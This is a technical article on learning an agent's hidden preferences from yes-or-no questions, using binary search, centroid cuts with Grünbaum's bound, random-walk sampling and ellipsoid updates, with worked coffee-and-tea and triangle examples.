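# Finding an agent's hidden preferences with yes-or-no questions that halve the set of candidates

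## What one yes-or-no choice reveals about a hidden preference

Preference elicitation is the study of how to learn what an agent wants by asking it questions or watching it choose. The agent can be a shopper, a survey respondent, a company or a program that picks actions, and the learner can be, for instance, a seller who has to set prices. People tend to be poor at stating what something is worth to them and better at choosing between two things, so economists and computer scientists often ask "would you accept this at price x?" and record only yes or no. Each answer rules out some of the preferences the agent might have. If the preference is a single number, the learner can find it by binary search. If it consists of several numbers, the possible preferences form a convex body, and each answer cuts off a slice of it.

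### One buyer, one number

Suppose a buyer's reservation price, the most she would pay for some item, is 0.63, where 1 stands for 100 euros. The learner knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. The learner offers the item at 0.5 and she accepts, so her price lies in [0.5, 1]. She then refuses at 0.75, accepts at 0.625, refuses at 0.6875 and refuses at 0.65625. After these five answers, the learner knows that her price lies between 0.625 and 0.65625, an interval of length 1/32.

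Each offer was at the midpoint of the remaining interval, so either answer removed half of it. After n answers, the interval has length 2^-n, and a learner who reports its midpoint is off by at most 2^-(n+1). Six questions are enough for an error below 0.01, and nine are enough for an error below 0.001.

No other plan of questioning can guarantee a shorter interval than halving. There are at most 2^n possible sequences of n yes-or-no answers, and the learner has only the answers to go on. The sequences therefore divide [0, 1] into at most 2^n pieces, at least one of which has length 2^-n or more. An offer at 0.9, for example, leaves only a tenth of the range if the answer is yes, but nine tenths if it is no.

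A yes-or-no answer does not show how far the buyer's limit is from the price offered. A buyer who would pay at most 0.51 and a buyer who would pay at most 0.99 both accept a price of 0.5, and the seller cannot tell them apart until a later offer falls between their limits.

### Several attributes

Most preferences involve more than one number. *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016) sets out the general problem. The hidden preference is a vector θ of d weights, where d is the dimension. Each question concerns a mix of attributes, represented by a direction u, which is also a list of d numbers. The agent's value for the mix is the dot product u·θ, which is the sum of each entry of u times the matching weight. The learner names a threshold x, and a yes means that u·θ is at least x.

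For example, a buyer might value a kilo of coffee at 0.3 and a kilo of tea at 0.4, so θ = (0.3, 0.4). A box holding 0.6 kilos of coffee and 0.8 kilos of tea has direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and is worth 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 to her. She accepts the box at any price up to 0.5.

The learner tracks the candidate set K, which contains every vector consistent with the answers so far. The equation u·θ = x describes a flat boundary through K (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and everything on one side of the boundary is a halfspace. After a yes, the learner keeps the part of K where u·θ is at least x, and after a no, it keeps the rest. Dividing K this way and discarding one side is called a cut.

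Each answer also keeps K convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies wholly inside it. If two vectors a and b both fit a yes, then u·a and u·b are each at least x. A mixture λa + (1−λ)b, with λ between 0 and 1, has value λ(u·a) + (1−λ)(u·b), which is also at least x. The same argument works for a no. So if K starts out convex, it stays in one piece and without dents after any number of answers. Lobel and colleagues start from the unit ball, all vectors of length at most 1, and note that any convex body inside it would also work.

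### Three ways to put the question

The posted price is the most familiar form. A firm that sells a huge number of slightly different products, such as advertising slots on web pages, cannot learn each one's value separately. It can instead describe each product by its features u, post a price x and see whether the product sells. Lobel and colleagues point out that drug dosing can work the same way. The patient's features are the direction, the dose is the threshold, and the doctor observes only whether the dose was below or above the ideal level.

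A second form of question offers a choice between a lottery and a sure outcome. The Global Preferences Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012, used it to measure attitudes to risk. According to Falk, Becker and colleagues in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, the interviewer first asked whether the respondent would prefer 160 euros for certain or an even chance of 300 euros or nothing. Choosing the sure sum lowered the next offer to 80 euros, and choosing the lottery raised it to 240. Five answers placed the respondent's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery, in one of 32 ranges, most of them 10 euros wide. Someone whose certainty equivalent is 185 euros chooses the lottery over 160 euros, the money at 240 and 200, the lottery over 180, and the money at 190.

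Because the intervals are nested, an error in one survey question left the earlier answers usable. One branch of the Urdu version in Pakistan offered 1,140 rupees instead of the planned 1,040. The 101 respondents who reached that branch had already given three sound answers, which narrowed the possibilities to groups 25 to 28, so the researchers recorded the midpoint, 26.5, for all of them.

The survey varied the sum of money and kept the lottery fixed, whereas the standard gamble of decision analysis keeps the sure outcome fixed and varies the probability. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses a standard gamble to test whether a rental car's utility exceeds a number q. The customer chooses between that car for certain and a gamble that yields the best possible car with probability q and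 the worst with probability 1−q. If the best car has utility 1 and the worst 0, the gamble's expected utility is q. Choosing the car therefore raises the lower bound on its utility to q, and choosing the gamble lowers the upper bound to q.

The third form is a payment for switching action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, give the simplest case. An agent has two actions, A and B, and prefers A by an unknown gap. The learner offers money for B, and the payment at which the agent starts to choose B equals the gap. If A is worth 0.7 and B 0.4, a payment of 0.2 changes nothing and a payment of 0.4 makes B the better choice. This fits the general scheme once θ lists the utilities of the actions and u has +1 for B and −1 for A: the agent switches when u·θ is at least minus the payment. (The example supposes an agent that reacts at once to each new payment,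 which agents that are still learning may not do.)

Suppose the agent has three or more actions. If it takes the paid action at payment p, then no alternative beats that action by more than p, which is a convex condition on θ. If it declines, the learner can conclude only that some alternative beats the paid action by at least p, and the set of vectors θ for which that holds need not be convex. The procedure in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) avoids this problem by searching separately for each action's gap to the best action. Each gap is a single number in [0, 1], so each search is one-dimensional.

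### What choices cannot reveal

Some facts about a utility function can't be learned from choices, however many the learner observes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this partial identifiability. They show that several reward functions, the numerical scores that a reinforcement-learning system tries to maximise, can fit even an unlimited supply of data. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves all choices among lotteries unchanged. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that preferences between stretches of an agent's behaviour determine the reward function up to these two changes.

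The remedy is normalisation, a convention for choosing one representative from all the equivalent utility functions. The form of the question determines what the convention must specify.

- A posted price needs none. Money supplies the unit, and buying nothing supplies the zero.
- In a standard gamble, the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Boutilier and colleagues keep the same two outcomes in every question so that all the answers sit on one scale.
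- A payment for switching settles the unit but not the level. Utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 produce the same behaviour as 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, because the gaps to the best action are 0, 0.3 and 0.6 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average from every entry, which turns both lists into 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The estimates of Yorulmaz and Başar also average zero.

The agent's threshold for accepting an option may also be unknown. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), each agent accepts a lottery when its expected utility reaches a private threshold. Doubling the utilities and the threshold together would change no answer. The procedure generally sets the threshold at 1 and the utility of one rejected option at 0. It then mixes that option with an accepted one and searches for the probability of the accepted option at which the mixture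 becomes acceptable. If that probability is 0.8, the accepted option's utility must be 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Normalisation also affects the geometry. If every question compares two actions, the entries of each u add up to zero, so adding the same constant to all the weights leaves every u·θ unchanged. Unless the learner fixes the overall level of the weights, the candidate set K therefore contains an infinite line through θ that no cut can shorten.

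Whether the lost information matters depends on how the learner will use the inferred preferences. Skalse and colleagues propose that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. This is true for picking the agent's favourite option, since changing the scale or shift doesn't alter which option comes first. But the ambiguity matters when adding up two people's utilities, because stretching one person's scale can change which option has the larger total.

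### Volume, width and precision

In one dimension, the length of the interval is the only measure the learner needs. In higher dimensions, the learner needs both volume and width. Volume (area, in two dimensions) measures how much of the candidate set is left. The width in a direction u is the difference between the largest and smallest values of u·θ over K, and it measures how uncertain the learner still is about that mix of attributes.

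In the coffee and tea example, suppose the learner knows at the start only that each of the buyer's weights lies between 0 and 1. K is then a square of area 1. The mixed box could be worth anything from 0 to 1.4, so the width in its direction is 1.4. The learner offers the box at 0.7, a threshold whose line runs through the centre of the square, and the buyer refuses. This halves the area to 0.5 and the width in the box's direction to 0.7. The width for tea alone shrinks only from 1 to 0.875, and the width for coffee alone stays at 1 because every coffee weight between 0 and 1 is still possible.

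The learner next offers a kilo of coffee at 0.5, the midpoint of the coffee prices still possible, and the buyer refuses again. This halves the range of possible coffee prices, but K was lopsided, so its area falls by only 31 percent, from 0.5 to about 0.34. Halving the width of a set always halves its size on a line, but doesn't always do so in a plane. An acceptance would have removed 69 percent of K.

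Lobel and colleagues use a thin rectangle to show that volume can also mislead. Suppose K is 1 long and 0.01 high. A horizontal cut through the middle and a vertical one each remove half the area, but the horizontal cut narrows the range of one weight from 0.01 to 0.005, while the vertical cut narrows the range of the other from 1 to 0.5. The vertical cut is much more useful, but a learner who measures only area would rate the two cuts equally.

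Precision, ε, is the largest error the learner will tolerate in the final estimate. Guessing the middle of the range in direction u gives an error of at most half the width, so precision ε for every mix of attributes requires every width to be at most 2ε. Query complexity is the number of questions needed to reach that point, which is about log₂(1/ε) for the single buyer.

### Who chooses the subject of the question

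A survey designer can choose both the direction and the threshold of a question, and so can the learner in Choo and colleagues' model, who composes the whole lottery. Either can look for a direction in which K is still wide and ask about that.

A shop has less freedom, because the customer or the stock determines which product is for sale and the seller controls only the price. *Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential* (Cosson, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) studies this version, called contextual search. In every round, an adversary reveals the direction and is free to choose the worst one for the learner. The learner then names a price and finds out only whether it was too high or too low. With one attribute, the adversary has nothing to choose, and the problem reduces to binary search.

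The two situations call for different measures of success. If nobody ever brings a box with tea in it, the seller will never learn the tea weight or need it. Researchers therefore judge such a learner by regret, its total loss over all rounds compared with knowing θ from the start. Cosson and colleagues define the loss in a round as the distance between the price and the true value, while Lobel and colleagues count the rounds in which that distance exceeds ε.

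### What the basic model assumes

The model so far assumes that the agent's value is linear in the hidden weights, but the value need not be linear in the features. In the car-rental problem of Boutilier and colleagues, 26 attributes combine into almost 62 billion possible cars, but the utility is a sum of 36 local terms with 435 unknown numbers in total. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) gives each feature its own piecewise linear curve and treats the rise along each piece as an unknown weight. This flexibility requires a larger d.

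The model also assumes that θ is fixed. If the agent's preferences drift, an old answer may rule out the vector that is now the true one. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) allows for drift by adding a safety buffer to each halfspace, so each cut removes less of the candidate set.

A third assumption is that respondents answer truthfully, but adaptive questions can give them a reason not to. In the survey's staircase, choosing the lottery raises the sure sum offered in the next question. The survey's questions were hypothetical, so nobody could profit from this. But experimenters commonly pay out one question picked at random, and a respondent who expects such a payment could gain by pretending to prefer the lottery. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) analyses this payment scheme for this kind of sequential search.

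Last, the model treats every answer as exact, even when the agent is close to indifferent, and this makes binary search fragile. If the buyer with a reservation price of 0.63 refuses at 0.5 by mistake, the learner moves to [0, 0.5] and offers 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375. She truthfully accepts each time, and the search closes in on 0.5 without a contradiction. Boutilier and colleagues remark that their strategies never ask a question that the user could answer inconsistently. This makes the questions efficient, but it also means that no answer can reveal a mistake in an earlier one. To catch the mistake, the learner would have to ask a question whose answer it believes it already knows.

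## Placing the threshold so that either answer removes much of the volume

When the buyer refused coffee at 0.5, her answer removed only 31 percent of the candidate set, even though 0.5 was the midpoint of the coffee prices still possible. At a price of one third, either answer would have removed exactly half. A threshold that halves the set exists for every convex candidate set and every direction.

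### Exact halving

Take a direction u of length 1, and let V(x) be the volume of the part of K where u·θ is at least x, which is the part a yes would leave. V(x) is the whole volume of K when x is the smallest value of u·θ over K, and zero when x is the largest. Raising the threshold from x to x + h moves a slab of thickness h from the yes side to the no side. The slab's volume is at most h times the largest cross-section of K, so V falls continuously and must equal half the volume of K at some threshold. There is only one such threshold, because every slab between the two extremes has positive volume.

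As in the one-dimensional search, no threshold can guarantee a larger reduction.

If the learner considers all the vectors in K equally likely, the halving threshold is the median of the resulting probability distribution of the agent's value u·θ. This median generally differs from the midpoint of the range of u·θ.

### One point for all directions

The median depends on the direction, so the learner can compute it only after it knows the question's direction. A single point p that gave a good cut in every direction would let a shop price its whole catalogue in advance, charging u·p for each mix u, and learn a lot from whichever customer came in first.

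Every line through the centre of a square or a disc cuts its area in half. A triangle has no such point. In the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), the halving lines parallel to the two short sides are θ₁ = 0.293 and θ₂ = 0.293. They cross where the weights add up to 0.586, but the weights add up to 0.707 on the halving line parallel to the long side, so the three lines do not meet at one point. Grünbaum (1960), in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes*, credits F. J. Dyson with showing that cuts through a point halve a convex body in every direction only if the body is symmetric about that point. A symmetric candidate set usually loses its symmetry after the first answer.

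The centroid c, the average of all the points of K, is the best general substitute. Because the dot product is linear, u·c is the average of u·θ over K. Setting the threshold at u·c therefore uses the mean of the agent's possible values, whereas exact halving would use the median.

In *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming*, Nemirovski (1994) presents the choice of a point as a game. One player bakes a convex pie, and the second player picks a point in it. The baker then makes a straight cut through that point and takes the larger piece. If the second player picks the centroid, Grünbaum's theorem guarantees them at least (d/(d+1))^d of the volume in d dimensions, because every plane through the centroid leaves at least that share on each side.

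This share is 1/2 for an interval, 4/9 in the plane, 27/64 (about 0.42) in three dimensions and 0.386 in ten. It keeps falling as d grows but stays above 1/e. Either answer to a question with the threshold u·c therefore removes at least 1/e of K's volume, or about 36.8 percent, however many weights θ has. Choosing a different point would not improve the general guarantee. Nemirovski notes that if K is a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent), then for any point in K, some cut through it leaves one side with at most (d/(d+1))^d of the volume.

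### Why a cone is the worst case

The proof starts by slicing K with planes perpendicular to u. Let t be the position of a slice along u, with t = 0 at the centroid, and let A(t) be the size of the slice, which is a length if K is flat and an area if K is solid. By Brunn's theorem, the (d−1)-th root of A(t) is a concave function of t, meaning that its graph never falls below the straight line between two of its points. For example, if two slices of a solid have areas 1 and 9, the square roots of their areas are 1 and 3, so the square root for the slice midway between them is at least 2 and its area is at least 4 (exactly 4 in a pyramid).

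Brunn's theorem follows from convexity. Because K is convex, the slice halfway between two others contains every midpoint between a point of one and a point of the other. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives the minimum size of such a set of midpoints. *Algorithmic Convex Geometry*, a set of lecture notes from 2011, proves the inequality first for boxes with parallel sides, where it reduces to the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. It then extends the proof to other shapes by building them from small boxes.

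Since only the sizes of the slices matter, Grünbaum replaces each slice with a round one of the same size, centred on a common axis. By Brunn's theorem, the radius of these round slices is a concave function of position along the axis, so the new body is convex. The volume on each side of the cut and the centroid's position along the axis stay the same.

We call the side with positive t the front and the other side the back. The next two steps turn the round body into a cone without changing the volume of either side.

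1. Replace the front with a cone that has the same volume and stands on the same base, the slice at t = 0. The old front had a concave outline, so it was at least as thick as the cone near the base and no longer than the cone. The replacement moves volume forward, away from the cut.
2. Extend the sides of the cone backwards until the back has its old volume again. Concavity also implies that the old back was nowhere wider than this extension, so the extension is no longer than the old back. Here too, volume moves forward, this time towards the cut.

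Both steps move the centroid forward or leave it in place, so the finished cone's centroid lies at the cut or in front of it. The front therefore contains everything between that centroid and the cone's tip, so its share of the volume is at least as large as that region's.

In a cone of height h, the slice at distance s from the tip has a size proportional to s^(d−1). The average distance from the tip is the integral of s^d from 0 to h divided by the integral of s^(d−1) over the same range, which is h·d/(d+1). The piece between the tip and the centroid is a copy of the whole cone, scaled down by d/(d+1) in all d dimensions, so its share of the volume is (d/(d+1))^d. Reversing u gives the same bound for the back. This bound equals 1/(1+1/d)^d, and (1+1/d)^d rises towards e without reaching it, so the bound stays above its limit of 1/e.

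A cone is the extreme case because its tip is long but contains little volume. The tip pulls the mean away from the median, as a few very large incomes pull average income above median income. *An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality*, from 2024, states that the bound is tight exactly when K is a cone and the cut is parallel to its base.

### Two questions about a triangle

Suppose the learner knows only that the buyer's weights for coffee and tea are nonnegative and that a kilo of each together is worth at most 1 to her. K is then the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), with centroid (1/3, 1/3). The learner asks about coffee, so u = (1, 0). If the buyer accepts at price x, the remaining candidates form a smaller triangle of the same shape, with short sides of length 1−x and (1−x)² of K's area.

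| Price of coffee | Share left after a yes | Share left after a no |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, the midpoint of the range | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 1/3, the centroid | 4/9, or 0.444 | 5/9, or 0.556 |
| 1 − 1/√2, or 0.293, exact halving | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The triangle is a cone with its tip at (1,0), and the cut is parallel to its base, so no centroid cut in the plane can be more uneven than this one. It still splits the triangle much more evenly than the midpoint cut does, and the difference grows with the number of weights. With ten non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, a yes at price 1/2 leaves 1/1024 of the volume, so a refusal removes less than 0.1 percent. At the centroid price of 1/11, a refusal removes 38.6 percent.

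Suppose the buyer refuses coffee at 1/3. The candidate set becomes a four-sided region with corners (0,0), (1/3,0), (1/3,2/3) and (0,1), and its centroid is (7/45, 19/45), or about (0.156, 0.422). If the next question is about tea, the centroid price is 0.422. A refusal leaves a rectangle with 50.7 percent of the region's area, and an acceptance leaves the other 49.3 percent. A price of 5/12, or about 0.417, would halve the region exactly. After two refusals, 28.1 percent of the original triangle remains, compared with 25 percent under exact halving.

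The remaining share cannot be as large as (5/9)², or 30.9 percent, although the theorem alone would allow it. A cut leaves 5/9 only when it divides a triangle and the answer keeps the larger piece. That piece has four sides, so the next centroid cut is more even. If the buyer had instead accepted coffee at 1/3, the candidate set would have been a triangle again, and a tea question at the new centroid price of 2/9 would again have split it 4/9 to 5/9, but the first answer would already have removed the larger part.

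### The number of cuts

After n halving cuts, 2^-n of the volume remains, so the learner needs log₂ F questions, rounded up, to shrink the volume by a factor F. After n centroid cuts, at most (1 − 1/e)^n remains. Setting this equal to 1/F and taking logarithms gives n = ln F / 0.4587, which is about 2.18 ln F or 1.51 log₂ F. In the worst case, cutting through the centroid takes about 1.5 times as many questions as exact halving.

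| Factor by which the volume shrinks | Exact halving | Centroid cuts, two weights | Centroid cuts, any number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | at most 12 | at most 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | at most 24 | at most 31 |

The figures for centroid cuts assume that every answer leaves the larger piece and that this piece is always as large as the theorem permits. The average case is much better. If all vectors in K are equally likely, a question that splits K into shares p and 1−p is worth −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) halvings on average. Even the most uneven split that a centroid cut can produce, 0.368 to 0.632, is worth 0.949 halvings.

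If the learner thinks some vectors in K are more likely than others, it may want each answer to remove a large share of the probability. The median still works for a single direction if the probability is spread smoothly. But the guarantee for a single point in all directions is much weaker. Grünbaum proves that for any probability distribution in d dimensions, there is a point such that every halfspace containing it holds at least 1/(d+1) of the probability, and that no larger share can be guaranteed in general. For example, with three types of buyer at the corners of a triangle, each a third of the population, no point can guarantee more than a third. With 100 weights, the guarantee is 1/101, compared with 1/e for volume.

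A different change is needed when the answers don't determine the scale of θ and the learner sets the length of θ to 1. The candidate set is then a patch on the surface of a sphere. In *The Spherical Grünbaum Inequality*, Myroshnychenko, Ryabogin and colleagues (2026) prove a counterpart of the theorem, with the best possible constant, for convex patches that fit inside an open hemisphere.

### Cuts that miss the centroid

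A learner who only estimates the centroid, or who rounds a price, will cut slightly to one side of the centroid. Lobel and colleagues show that if w is the width of K in direction u, a plane up to w/(d+1)² from the centroid still leaves at least 1/e² of the volume, or 13.5 percent, on each side.

A short proof of the lemma starts from an argument in *Approximating a convex body by a polytope using the epsilon-net theorem* (2017). Suppose the plane has moved forward from the centroid by a fraction ϑ of the distance to p, the point of K that lies furthest forward. Shrinking the part of K that was originally in front of the plane towards p by the factor 1−ϑ gives a copy that lies inside K, because K is convex, and entirely in front of the moved plane. The copy has (1−ϑ)^d times the volume of the original part, which held at least 1/e of K's volume. The moved plane therefore leaves at least (1−ϑ)^d/e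 of K's volume in front of it, while the part behind it has only grown.

To finish the proof, Lobel and colleagues show that the centroid is at least w/(d+1) from either end of K in direction u. The cone is again the extreme case, since its centroid is exactly that far from its base. A shift of w/(d+1)² is therefore at most 1/(d+1) of the way to the end. With ϑ = 1/(d+1), the factor (1−ϑ)^d is (d/(d+1))^d, which is at least 1/e. Multiplying this bound by the other factor of 1/e gives 1/e².

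For the coffee question in the triangle, w is 1 and (d+1)² is 9, so the lemma allows any price between 2/9 and 4/9. At 4/9, a yes leaves 31 percent of the area, far more than the guaranteed 13.5 percent. If each answer removed only the guaranteed minimum, shrinking the volume by a factor of 1,000 would take 48 questions instead of 16.

The permitted error shrinks quickly with the dimension. With ten weights, it is less than 1 percent of the width. Some shrinkage is unavoidable, as Nemirovski illustrates with a ball. A line halfway between the centre and the edge of a disc cuts off about a fifth of the area, but a plane halfway between the centre and the surface of a 64-dimensional ball cuts off less than one part in 100,000 of the volume.

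A bound stated in standard deviations allows a larger error in the threshold than one based on the width. *Centroids and equilibrium points of convex bodies*, a survey from 2024, reports a theorem by Bertsimas and Vempala that amounts to a guarantee that each side keeps at least 1/e − t of the volume if the threshold is t standard deviations of u·θ from its mean over K. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation therefore leaves at least 26.8 percent on each side, in any number of dimensions. Suppose, for example, that K is the set of all lists of 100 non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, and that the question is about one of the weights. A tenth of a standard deviation is then about 0.001, ten times the error that the lemma based on the width allows.

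### The centre-of-gravity method

Cutting through the centroid comes from convex optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. A. Yu. Levin in the Soviet Union and D. J. Newman in the United States independently invented the centre-of-gravity method in 1965, and Newman described it in *Location of the maximum on unimodal surfaces*. The method, which in one dimension is ordinary bisection, keeps a convex set that contains the lowest point and measures the function's slope at the set's centroid. The function is at least as high everywhere on the uphill side of the plane through the centroid as it is at the centroid, so the method discards that side and repeats the procedure with the rest.

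The optimiser has to choose a point before knowing the direction of the cut, because the slope at that point determines the direction. The guest in the pie game has the same problem, so the method needs a point that works for every direction. A seller who sees the product before naming a price doesn't have this problem and could use the exact halving threshold instead.

Some preference problems put the learner in the optimiser's position. In *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026), the learner proposes a complete ranking of n items and is told only one pair that it ordered wrongly. The candidate set contains all the score vectors, with entries between 0 and 1, that fit the corrections so far. The learner ranks the items by their scores at the centroid of this set. Any correction then rules out a halfspace that contains the centroid, so it removes at least 1/e of the volume.

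For the optimiser, a small remaining volume guarantees a good result. To show this, Nemirovski compares the remaining set with a copy of the original set, shrunk by a factor ε towards the lowest point. The copy has ε^d of the original volume, and because the function is convex, its values on the copy exceed the minimum by at most a fraction ε of its whole range. Once the remaining set is smaller than the copy, the method must have discarded some point of the copy, which it does only if it has already measured a centroid with a value at least as low. Putting F = 1/ε^d into the formula for centroid cuts gives about 2.18·d·ln(1/ε) steps, or 101 steps for ten dimensions and an error of 1 percent. Nemirovski also proves that, once ε is small enough, every method needs a number of steps proportional to d·ln(1/ε) in the worst case, so the centre-of-gravity method is optimal up to a constant factor.

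A candidate set with a tiny volume can still be wide in some direction, so this argument doesn't carry over to a learner who wants to know θ itself. The guarantee for each cut still holds, and it doesn't require the exact centroid, which is generally hard to compute. According to *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026), a cut through an approximate centroid from a random walk still removes a constant share of the volume with high probability.

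## Computing the cut with random samples or ellipsoids

A learner can work out the centroid of the candidate set K by hand when there are only two weights to find, but with fifty weights and a few hundred answers, K has far too many corners to list, and computing the exact centroid is impractical. The learner can instead cut through the average of random points from K, or through the centre of an ellipsoid that encloses K. Sampling takes more computation than the ellipsoid method but far fewer questions. Survey designers often use another point, the analytic centre, which maximises the product of the distances to the faces of K.

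### Why the exact centroid is out of reach

*Approximating the Centroid is Hard* (Rademacher, 2007) proves that computing the centroid of a body bounded by flat faces is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check, such as counting the seating plans that keep certain guests apart. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Few researchers expect such a method to exist, since counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one.

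The proof uses centroids to compute volumes. When a plane cuts a body in two, the centroid of the whole body lies on the line between the centroids of the pieces, and the volumes of the pieces are in inverse ratio to their centroids' distances from it. In the coffee and tea triangle, for example, the centroid has a coffee weight of 1/3. The cut at that price leaves pieces whose centroids have coffee weights of 5/9 and 7/45. The distances are 10/45 and 8/45, so the areas are in the ratio 4 to 5. Anyone who could compute centroids could therefore find the volume of the final body by starting with a cube of volume 1, adding the constraints one at a time and multiplying the fractions of volume that each one keeps.

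The problem is #P-hard even for order polytopes, which each consist of all lists of weights between 0 and 1 that obey a set of rules of the form "weight i is at most weight j". A learner who only asks which of two attributes matters more to the agent ends up with such a candidate set. Its volume is the share of all rankings of the attributes that fit the answers, and Brightwell and Winkler had already shown that counting those rankings is #P-hard.

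Rademacher also shows that a deterministic polynomial-time method cannot always get within σ/100 of the centroid if it can only test whether a given point lies in K. Here σ is the standard deviation of K in its narrowest direction. Randomised methods can do better by averaging a number of random points proportional to d.

### How many random points the learner needs

A rough estimate of the centroid is enough, since either answer is still guaranteed to remove more than a quarter of the volume when the threshold is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the learner averages u·θ over N independent random points of K, the error is typically 1/√N standard deviations, or about a tenth for a hundred points.

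This calculation is for one direction. A learner who has to choose a point before knowing the direction needs more samples, because an adversary can pick the direction in which the estimate is worst. The error in that direction is about √(d/N) standard deviations, so keeping it to a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 100d points, or 1,000 for ten weights.

If the learner knows u before it sets the threshold, it has little reason to use the centroid, because it can estimate the exact halving threshold from the same samples. It computes u·θ for each sample and takes the median. For the coffee question in the triangle, the sample median approaches 0.293, the price that halves the area, while the sample mean approaches 0.333. The share of K above the sample median typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√N), whatever the shape or dimension of K. With 1,000 independent samples, that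 is 1.6 percentage points, so about 95 percent of the time each side has between 47 and 53 percent of the volume.

### Sampling by a random walk

The simplest way to sample K is to draw points from the original set and discard those that contradict an answer. But after 20 halving cuts, only about one draw in a million is kept. *Solving Convex Programs by Random Walks* (Bertsimas and Vempala, 2004) instead uses a random walk inside K. *Geometric Random Walks* (Vempala, 2005) describes such a walk as a sequence of moves to nearby points, each drawn from a distribution that depends only on the current point. The version called hit-and-run works as follows.

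1. **Walk.** From the current point, choose a random direction and find the segment of that line that lies inside K. Move to a random point on the segment, and repeat until the position has almost nothing to do with where the walk began.
2. **Round.** Use a first batch of samples to estimate how spread out K is in each direction. Rescale the coordinates so that the spread is about equal in all of them.
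3. **Average.** Collect samples from the rounded body and take their mean, or the median of u·θ if u is known.
4. **Cut.** Ask the question, discard the side that the answer rules out, and start again from the samples that survive.

The learner can run the walk without listing K's corners. Suppose K is the four-sided region that remained after the buyer refused coffee at 1/3, and the walk is at (0.1, 0.5). If the random direction is (1, 1), the next point is (0.1 + s, 0.5 + s) for some number s. The coffee weight cannot be negative, so s is at least −0.1, and the weights cannot add up to more than 1, so s is at most 0.2. The other two constraints allow a wider range. The learner picks s at random between −0.1 and 0.2. In general, the learner checks each past answer once per step.

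Rounding matters because the walk is slow in a long, thin body, where most random directions point across it and allow only tiny steps. Lovász and Vempala proved that the number of steps hit-and-run needs is at most proportional to d³(R/r)², apart from a logarithmic factor, where R is the radius of a ball containing K and r is the radius of a ball inside it. For a rectangle 1 long and 0.01 high, (R/r)² is about 10,000. Rescaling the rectangle into a square reduces this to 2. Rescaling multiplies all volumes by the same factor and maps the centroid of K to the centroid of the rounded body, so a cut through the rounded body's centroid becomes a cut through K's centroid when the rescaling is undone.

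Bertsimas and Vempala's method makes a number of cuts proportional to d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs roughly d cuts, d samples per cut, d³ steps per sample and d² operations per step, or about d⁷ arithmetic operations in total. d⁷ is ten million for ten weights, which is trivial for a computer, and 100 trillion for a hundred weights.

### Enclosing the candidates in an ellipsoid

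The ellipsoid method avoids sampling by keeping a simpler set than K. Khachiyan used it to give the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, the set of all θ with (θ − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and the matrix Q describes the stretching. The learner starts with an ellipsoid that contains every possible θ and sets its threshold at u·c, which cuts the ellipsoid exactly in half. It then encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and repeats.

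*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the update explicitly. After a yes, let b = Qu/√(uᵀQu), the vector from the centre to the point of the ellipsoid furthest in direction u. The new centre is c + b/(d+1), and the new matrix is (d²/(d²−1))·(Q − (2/(d+1))·bbᵀ). After a no, the learner uses −u in place of u.

For example, let the ellipsoid be a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and suppose a yes rules out the left half. The smallest ellipse around the right half is centred at (1/3, 0) and extends 2/3 to the left and right of its centre and 1.155 up and down. Its area is 77 percent of the disc's, so the step removes only 23 percent, although the answer ruled out half. The ellipse extends left to x = −1/3, so it includes some of the vectors that the answer had just ruled out.

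In d dimensions, the same update multiplies the half-length of a ball by d/(d+1) in the direction of the cut and by d/√(d²−1) in each of the other d−1 directions. The volume therefore changes by the factor

(d/(d+1)) · (d²/(d²−1))^((d−1)/2).

Since 1 + y is never more than e^y, the first part is at most e^(−1/(d+1)) and the second is at most e^(1/(2(d+1))), so their product is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). This holds for every ellipsoid, because stretching a ball leaves ratios of volumes unchanged.

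Shrinking the volume by a factor F thus takes at most 2(d+1)·ln F cuts. The table gives the numbers for ten weights and F = 100^10, which corresponds to shrinking the set 100-fold in every direction.

| Method | Cuts needed |
|---|---|
| Exact halving | 67 |
| Exact centroid | at most 101 |
| Approximate centroid, off by a tenth of a standard deviation | at most 148 |
| Ellipsoid | at most 1,014 |

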